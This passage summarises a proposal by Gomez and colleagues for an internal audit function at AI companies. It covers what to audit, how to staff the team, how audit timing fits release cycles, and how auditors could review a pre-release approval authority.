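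Gomez and colleagues describe how an audit team would work, distinguishing between audits of the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and the company's decision-making. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger but costs the most, and its findings go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap and their findings last longer, but they can miss technical failures. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures, yet it failed to fix a known flaw that hackers then used.

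They think the most flexible staffing arrangement is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees could handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders would add skills and credibility. This would require more coordination and cause some confusion over who is responsible for a finding.

Timing is the hardest part of the design by Gomez and colleagues. Companies in other industries usually audit their high-risk areas once a year, but an AI company with a major release every 110 days would release about three models between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or 38 to 51 per cent of the time between releases, and gives only limited assurance. Automated checks could run all the time, but someone would have to check the software that runs them. Gomez and colleagues leave open how auditors should assess safeguards unique to AI, and they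 did not test their design at a company.

An audit team that reports after the event is a poor substitute for an authority that can withhold consent, but it could review that authority's work. It could compare the reasons given for past refusals and exceptions, check whether managers had relabelled releases to avoid review, and inspect the conditions under which the authority ran its own dangerous tests. To do this, the auditors would have to report to the board separately from the head of the authority.
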